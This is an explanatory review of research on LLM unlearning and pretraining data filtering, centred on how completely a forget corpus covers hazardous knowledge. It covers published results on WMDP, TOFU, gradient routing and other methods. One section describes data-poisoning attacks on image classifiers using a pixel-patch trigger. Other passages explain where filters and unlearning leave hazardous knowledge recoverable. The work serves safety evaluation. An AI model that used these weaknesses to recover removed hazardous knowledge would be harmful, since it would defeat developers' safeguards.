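The invented test results for the Tessel Valley railway gave e = 0.875 and g = 0.43. The table compares wider coverage with wider generalization.

| Share of facts covered (k) | Generalization ratio (g) | Knowledge left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 0.43 | 17.5% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 16.9% |

Raising coverage from 50% to 90% does about as much good as doubling the generalization ratio. The reason is easier to see in a rearranged version of the formula:

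$$(1-e) + e\,(1-k)(1-g)$$

k and g are interchangeable here, so halving the share of facts that the corpus omits has the same effect as halving the distance between g and 1. To leave only 15% of the knowledge, a developer must cover 95% of the facts if g is 0.43, but only 71% if g is 0.9. Even full coverage can't reduce the remaining knowledge below 12.5%, because the model keeps that much of its accuracy on facts in the corpus.

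The model treats e and g as fixed, although in practice both may change with the corpus. It also counts only the answers a language model still gives, so a low figure may mean that knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the 200 Tessel Valley trains fall into three groups, which the forget corpus covers unequally. With the same e and g, and g at 0.43, the formula gives these results:

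| Trains | Number | Covered | Knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 160 | 95% | 15% |
| Weekend | 30 | 80% | 22.5% |
| Night | 10 | 0% | 62.5% |
| All | 200 | 88% | 18.5% |

A person who wants to travel at night can still get most of the times from the model, even though the overall figures look good. Adding the eight missing weekday trains would lower the average to 16.5% but wouldn't help with the night trains. Coverage of hazardous knowledge is probably uneven in the same way. Li and colleagues deliberately kept red facts out of their public corpus, so it could cover almost none of them even if it covers the rest of biology well. A single missing fact can also matter more than all the others if it is the one step a user can't find elsewhere.

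The number of documents in a corpus is a poor measure of k. If Pal and colleagues' coreset effect comes partly from articles that repeat the same facts, adding thousands of articles may add very few new facts.

### Textbooks written by a model

Hiring experts to curate a forget corpus is expensive, and a developer may not know which sources cover a new subject. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the corpus given only the subject's name. GPT-4o-mini listed 10 subfields. For each subfield, it wrote 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school to PhD level, and then wrote five short chapters on each of the 800 bullet points. The forget corpus consists of the 20,000 longest sentences from those chapters.

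They compared these textbooks with the WMDP papers and with two cheaper corpora. One contains passages that GPT-4o-mini picked out of large public text collections, and the other contains key facts that the same model listed when given a single keyword. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning. RR (Representation Rerouting) pushes a model's activations on forget texts away from their original direction.

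| Model and method | Expert papers | Textbooks | Filtered passages | Key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (67.5% before), RMU | 30.9% | 30.9% | 31.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B, RR | 28.0% | 31.8% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 32.3% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| Llama3-8B (71.0% before), RMU | 27.8% | 49.2% | 56.7% | 71.2% |
| Llama3-8B, RR | 29.2% | 37.7% | 26.8% | 67.2% |
| Llama3-8B, ELM | 56.7% | 45.0% | 39.6% | 51.3% |

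With RMU on Mistral, the textbooks worked as well as the expert papers. The textbooks probably did not state most of the specialist facts in the test, since half of their outline was for schoolchildren and the writer started from one word. The result therefore suggests that forgetting spread well beyond the stated facts. But with RMU on Llama3, the same textbooks removed only 47% of the above-chance accuracy, compared with 94% for the papers, so a corpus that is complete enough for one model may not be for another.

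That gap could have causes other than coverage. Zhu and colleagues chose each run's settings using a score that weighted forgetting and general ability equally. The textbook run on Llama3 left general ability intact, while the one on Mistral lowered it by 9%, so unlearning may have been weaker on Llama3. Zhu and colleagues also compared the corpora by their effects and didn't count how many of the tested facts each one states.

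Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to testing coverage. They removed steps from the outline and measured how much wording the resulting texts shared. Without the bullet points, the biology and cybersecurity corpora both became more repetitive. The average trade-off score fell from 17.8 to 13.5 for biology but barely changed for cybersecurity, going from 17.3 to 17.4. Varied wording is only a rough sign of varied facts, since a writer can word the same fact in many ways. Still, these results suggest that a broad corpus matters more for some subjects than for others.

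The textbooks also worked better than the original text in one case. In a test of RMU on Llama3 and the Harry Potter novels, unlearning with excerpts lowered the model's score on questions about the novels from 75.6% to 36.8%, and unlearning with model-written textbooks lowered it to 26.2%. The excerpts also reduced the model's general ability by about a third, while the textbooks reduced it by 2%. A page of a novel may contain a lot of dialogue and few facts, so a summary can cover more of the story in fewer words.

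A textbook written by GPT-4o-mini will leave out any dangerous fact that GPT-4o-mini never learned or refuses to output, even if the model that needs unlearning has learned that fact.

### Asking the model what it remembers

One way to build a forget corpus is to question the model before unlearning. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGE, a system that does this given only the name of the person to be forgotten. It asks the model ten times to recall statements about that person and extracts the names, dates and events in the answers. It keeps those that appear in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the benchmark. Then it asks how each of these relates to the person, which brings up further items, and repeats the process for two or three rounds. Finally, the model turns the connections into questions and answers for unlearning.

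In their main experiments on real celebrities, Li, Zhang and colleagues required the questions to cover at least 90% of the items they had recovered. When they relaxed this requirement, forgetting weakened, while knowledge about related people stayed fairly stable. This supports the idea that coverage matters, although a corpus that covers fewer items may also give the model less training.

The 90% refers to items that the questioning found, so it doesn't show how much of the model's knowledge the corpus covers. Researchers can check coverage for invented authors, because they know every fact the model learned about them in extra training. MAGE recovered one such author's birthplace, birth year, genre, prize and some of his books, but missed his gender and his parents' jobs. A simpler method, which asks the model directly for questions and answers about the author, found the parents' jobs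 but missed the prize and all the books, though either list would have looked reasonable on its own.

MAGE also tested whether the statements in a forget corpus need to be true. It used GPT-4 to label each generated question and answer as true or false, then unlearned with mixtures that ranged from entirely false to entirely true. The proportion made little difference. If a corpus of false statements works about as well as a corpus of true ones, the model can't be forgetting only the facts that the corpus states, which raises doubts about what coverage means.

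The format of the questions may explain this. The answer is always the name of the person to forget, and training acts only on the answer. A question such as "Which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014?" trains the model not to produce "Taylor Swift", and the same question with the wrong year would have much the same effect. Learning to avoid a name may be enough for a person, whose name appears in most questions about them. A hazardous subject has no single name to avoid, so its forget corpus may need to cover much more.

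### Changing coverage while keeping the corpus the same size

The simpler method in that comparison comes from Ma, Feng and colleagues' *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024). They studied what happens when a developer wants a model to forget everything about a person but has to guess which facts the model has learned. Their main model, Llama2-7B, had learned TOFU's questions and answers, 20 for each invented author. They asked the model to write 20 questions and answers about each of 20 authors and used these as the forget set.

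To measure coverage, they matched each generated pair with the most similar real pair. If S_T is the set of real pairs and M(j) is the similarity of the best generated pair matched to real pair j, or zero if there is none, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S_T|}\sum_{j} M(j)$$

The generated sets had a coverage of only 0.31. Replacing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the generated pairs with real ones raised coverage to 0.45, 0.60, 0.79 and 1.00. The forget set always had 20 pairs, so better coverage didn't require more training data. As coverage rose, for most of the five methods, the unlearned model became harder to distinguish from one that had never learned about the author, and its general ability stayed about the same.

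The two ends of this range give a rough estimate of g. If r is the fall in accuracy with the generated pairs divided by the fall with the real pairs, the coverage model implies

$$g = \frac{r-k}{1-k}$$

The table applies this to the published scores, with coverage of 0.31. Accuracy, the share of questions for which the model ranks the correct answer above five false ones, was 65.5% before unlearning.

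| Method | Accuracy after unlearning real pairs | Accuracy after unlearning generated pairs | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 22.5% | 43.3% | 0.30 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on retain texts | 21.3% | 42.5% | 0.30 |
| Gradient difference | 39.5% | 44.5% | 0.72 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 32.3% | 53.0% | 0.09 |

The fifth method, which trains the model to refuse, left accuracy at about 51% with either set. NPO worked well with the complete set but poorly when it had to generalize, so a developer who tested it only with a complete corpus would overestimate it. Gradient difference seems to generalize best, but partly because the model forgot less with the complete set.

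These values of g are illustrative. The coverage score measures similarity between sentences, and two sentences can look alike while stating different facts. If the generated pairs covered only 10% of the facts, g would be 0.31 for NPO and 0.46 for gradient ascent. The real pairs also use the same questions as the test, so some of their advantage may come from familiar wording. Ma and colleagues took each score at the point in training where forgetting first peaked, and that point may differ between the two sets.

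Making the forget set larger was a poor way to improve its coverage:

| Generated pairs | Coverage | Average rounds of questioning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 6 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 17 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 36 |

Because the model kept repeating itself, doubling the coverage took 36 times as much questioning. Larger forget sets improved forgetting, but with four of the five methods they also reduced general ability, probably because they required more training steps. Developers may therefore do better to replace repetitive texts with ones that cover new facts than to keep adding texts.

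An incomplete forget corpus doesn't always leave knowledge behind. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) compares two ways of building a corpus from facts a model lists about a target such as Harry Potter. The first lets the model list facts freely. The second gives it a type of relation to complete, such as whom Harry Potter defeated. The second method covered nearly 90% of the known facts, but accuracy on the target fell to 0% with either corpus. The more complete corpus mainly helped the model keep its other knowledge.

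That result makes sense if unlearning with the narrower corpus damaged the model's knowledge broadly, removing facts the corpus left out along with unrelated ones. A more complete corpus can let a developer use a more selective method and still remove all the targeted knowledge.

### When developers find only part of the bad data

Developers who discover that someone has tampered with their training data face a related problem, because they rarely find all the tampered data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with image classifiers, which let them control exactly how much of the bad data each unlearning method received.

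In one test, 1% of the training images had a small patch of white pixels added and were all given the same label. A model trained on this data learns to give that label whenever it detects the patch. In a second test, labels were swapped between two classes, such as cats and dogs, so that the model confused them. Each unlearning method then received between 10% and 100% of the altered images and was scored on how often the model classified affected images correctly.

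Retraining from scratch without the identified images worked when the developers had identified every altered image. With the white patch, it brought no improvement when they had identified less than 80% of the altered images, because the model relearned the same error from the rest. With the swapped labels, the results of retraining improved steadily as the developers identified more of the altered images.

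SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, showed the opposite pattern. It removed the effect of the white patch when given only 10% of the altered images, but it did not reduce the confusion between classes. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights mattered far more for the patch than for ordinary images, but they found no such concentration for the confusion. SSD also lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another.

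*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that existing methods degrade rapidly when less than 80% of the forget data has been identified. The original results don't support 80% as a general rule, because the effect of missing data depended on both the method and the kind of damage.

A hazardous subject may resemble both tests. Its technical vocabulary is a shared feature, like the white patch, and a method that reacts to it can work from a small sample. The individual facts are separate, and each may appear in many documents, so removing only some of those documents leaves the fact in the training data. A further risk is that a language model's retain set can contain hazardous facts that the developer overlooked. In the image experiments, undetected altered images stayed in the retain set, so methods that trained on it reinforced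 the damage.

### Filtering text before training

Developers can also keep hazardous text out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data. They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget corpus, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage. The weaker filter passed flagged documents from the final stage to a trained classifier, which cleared some, so only 5% of that data was removed.

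Here the forget corpus supplies the filter with a list of terms, rather than supplying facts for the model to forget. The filter can remove a document about a fact the corpus never states if the document uses two of the listed terms. A developer can also read the list and add to it, which isn't possible with whatever features RMU picks up during training. But the filter will miss hazardous text that uses other words, and the model will learn from that text normally.

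O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more documents than necessary so that they would miss fewer hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that their classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. At those rates, catching 980 of 1,000 hazardous documents would mean also flagging about 1,250 harmless ones.

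Even a figure of 98% measures the share of documents caught, not the share of facts. If 50 documents state a fact and the filter independently has a 2% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 64% of the time. One document may not be enough for the model to learn the fact. The larger danger is that misses cluster, for instance in a specialty with its own terms. The filter could then catch nearly every document on some facts and very few on others.

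For the facts it catches, filtering is harder to undo than safeguards added after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as the models with those safeguards. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

### Routing knowledge into a part that can be deleted

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to reduce the harm from missed text. The developer sets aside a small part of the network for hazardous knowledge and deletes it after training. Shilov and colleagues tested a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which treats three kinds of text differently:

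1. Text labelled hazardous can change only the weights in the part that the developer will delete.
2. For text labelled harmless, training switches that part off, so the model learns to work without it.
3. Text without a confident label can change all the weights.

In gradient routing, hazardous text that developers miss is left unlabelled. Once the part of the model set aside for deletion has begun to specialise, it already responds to this kind of text, and further training on it tends to strengthen that part. In measurements on a small model, unlabelled hazardous text mostly changed the weights set aside for deletion. Shilov and colleagues report that gradient routing still worked when developers had identified only half of the hazardous text, a level at which filtering fails.

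One experiment compared filtering, gradient routing and SGTM by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and leaving a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With filtering, the model's error on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few stories got through, which means it was learning the language. The error dropped more slowly with gradient routing and SGTM. SGTM was best at keeping Spanish out whenever some stories were missing labels, but its model was worse at English than the filtered one.

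A language is unusually well suited to routing but hard to filter out. Spanish stories all teach the same vocabulary and grammar, so a model can learn from a few missed stories much of what it would have learned from the rest. The same overlap helps the set-aside part recognise unlabelled stories. Hazardous facts have less in common, so a filter that misses one document may let in only the facts in that document, but routing may not recognise a fact from an unfamiliar specialty.

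In a second experiment, with a more realistic target, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with two filters, one that removed articles classified as biology and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did, though it needed about 6% more computation to learn general knowledge.

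The team then retrained each model on biology to see how much text would restore normal performance. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens. The model from the weaker filter needed 85 million, and the models from SGTM and the stricter filter each needed 92 million. Shilov and colleagues also found that hazardous knowledge leaked less into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Current systems are far larger, so it is uncertain whether this trend continues at their size.

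In the coverage model, filtering is highly effective for facts whose documents it catches (e close to 1) but has little effect on the rest (g close to 0), so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the facts it misses. Routing is meant to achieve a higher g. RMU may have a higher g still, but retraining restores much of the knowledge.

### What developers should report about coverage

A developer should first report which set of facts the coverage figure is a share of. The best choice is a list of facts that the model reliably knew before unlearning, and the developer should explain how it compiled the list. The figure should also cover only the texts actually used for unlearning, which may be a small part of a released corpus.

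No list of facts will be complete, but two independent lists can be used to estimate how many facts both missed. Suppose one method finds 60 facts, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first method found 60% of the second's facts, so if the methods are independent, there are about 100 facts in total. The combined list has 80, which leaves about 20 that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. In practice, both methods will tend to find the facts that a model recalls most easily, so the true number of missing facts is probably higher.

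The developer should report accuracy before and after unlearning separately for facts the corpus states and facts it doesn't, alongside scores on harmless facts from the same field. It should break these figures down by specialty and level of hazard, and give the worst result as well as the average. For red facts, people with clearance can run the tests and publish only the number of facts, the share covered and the scores. If they ask open-ended questions about 100 randomly chosen red facts and the model answers none correctly, up to about 3% of such facts could still be accessible, at the 95% confidence level.

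It would also help to repeat the unlearning with a random half of the covered facts held out. If the model scores hardly higher on those facts than it did after the original unlearning, the developer has evidence that scattered gaps like these matter little. This is weaker evidence about gaps in a specialty that the corpus ignores, so another run should leave out a whole specialty.

Finally, the developer should search the retain set for the facts on the list and report any overlap. A developer who filters the training data should report the share of hazardous documents that the filter misses. Experts should find the documents for this test without using the filter's list of terms, because a search with those terms would leave out the documents that the filter is most likely to miss.
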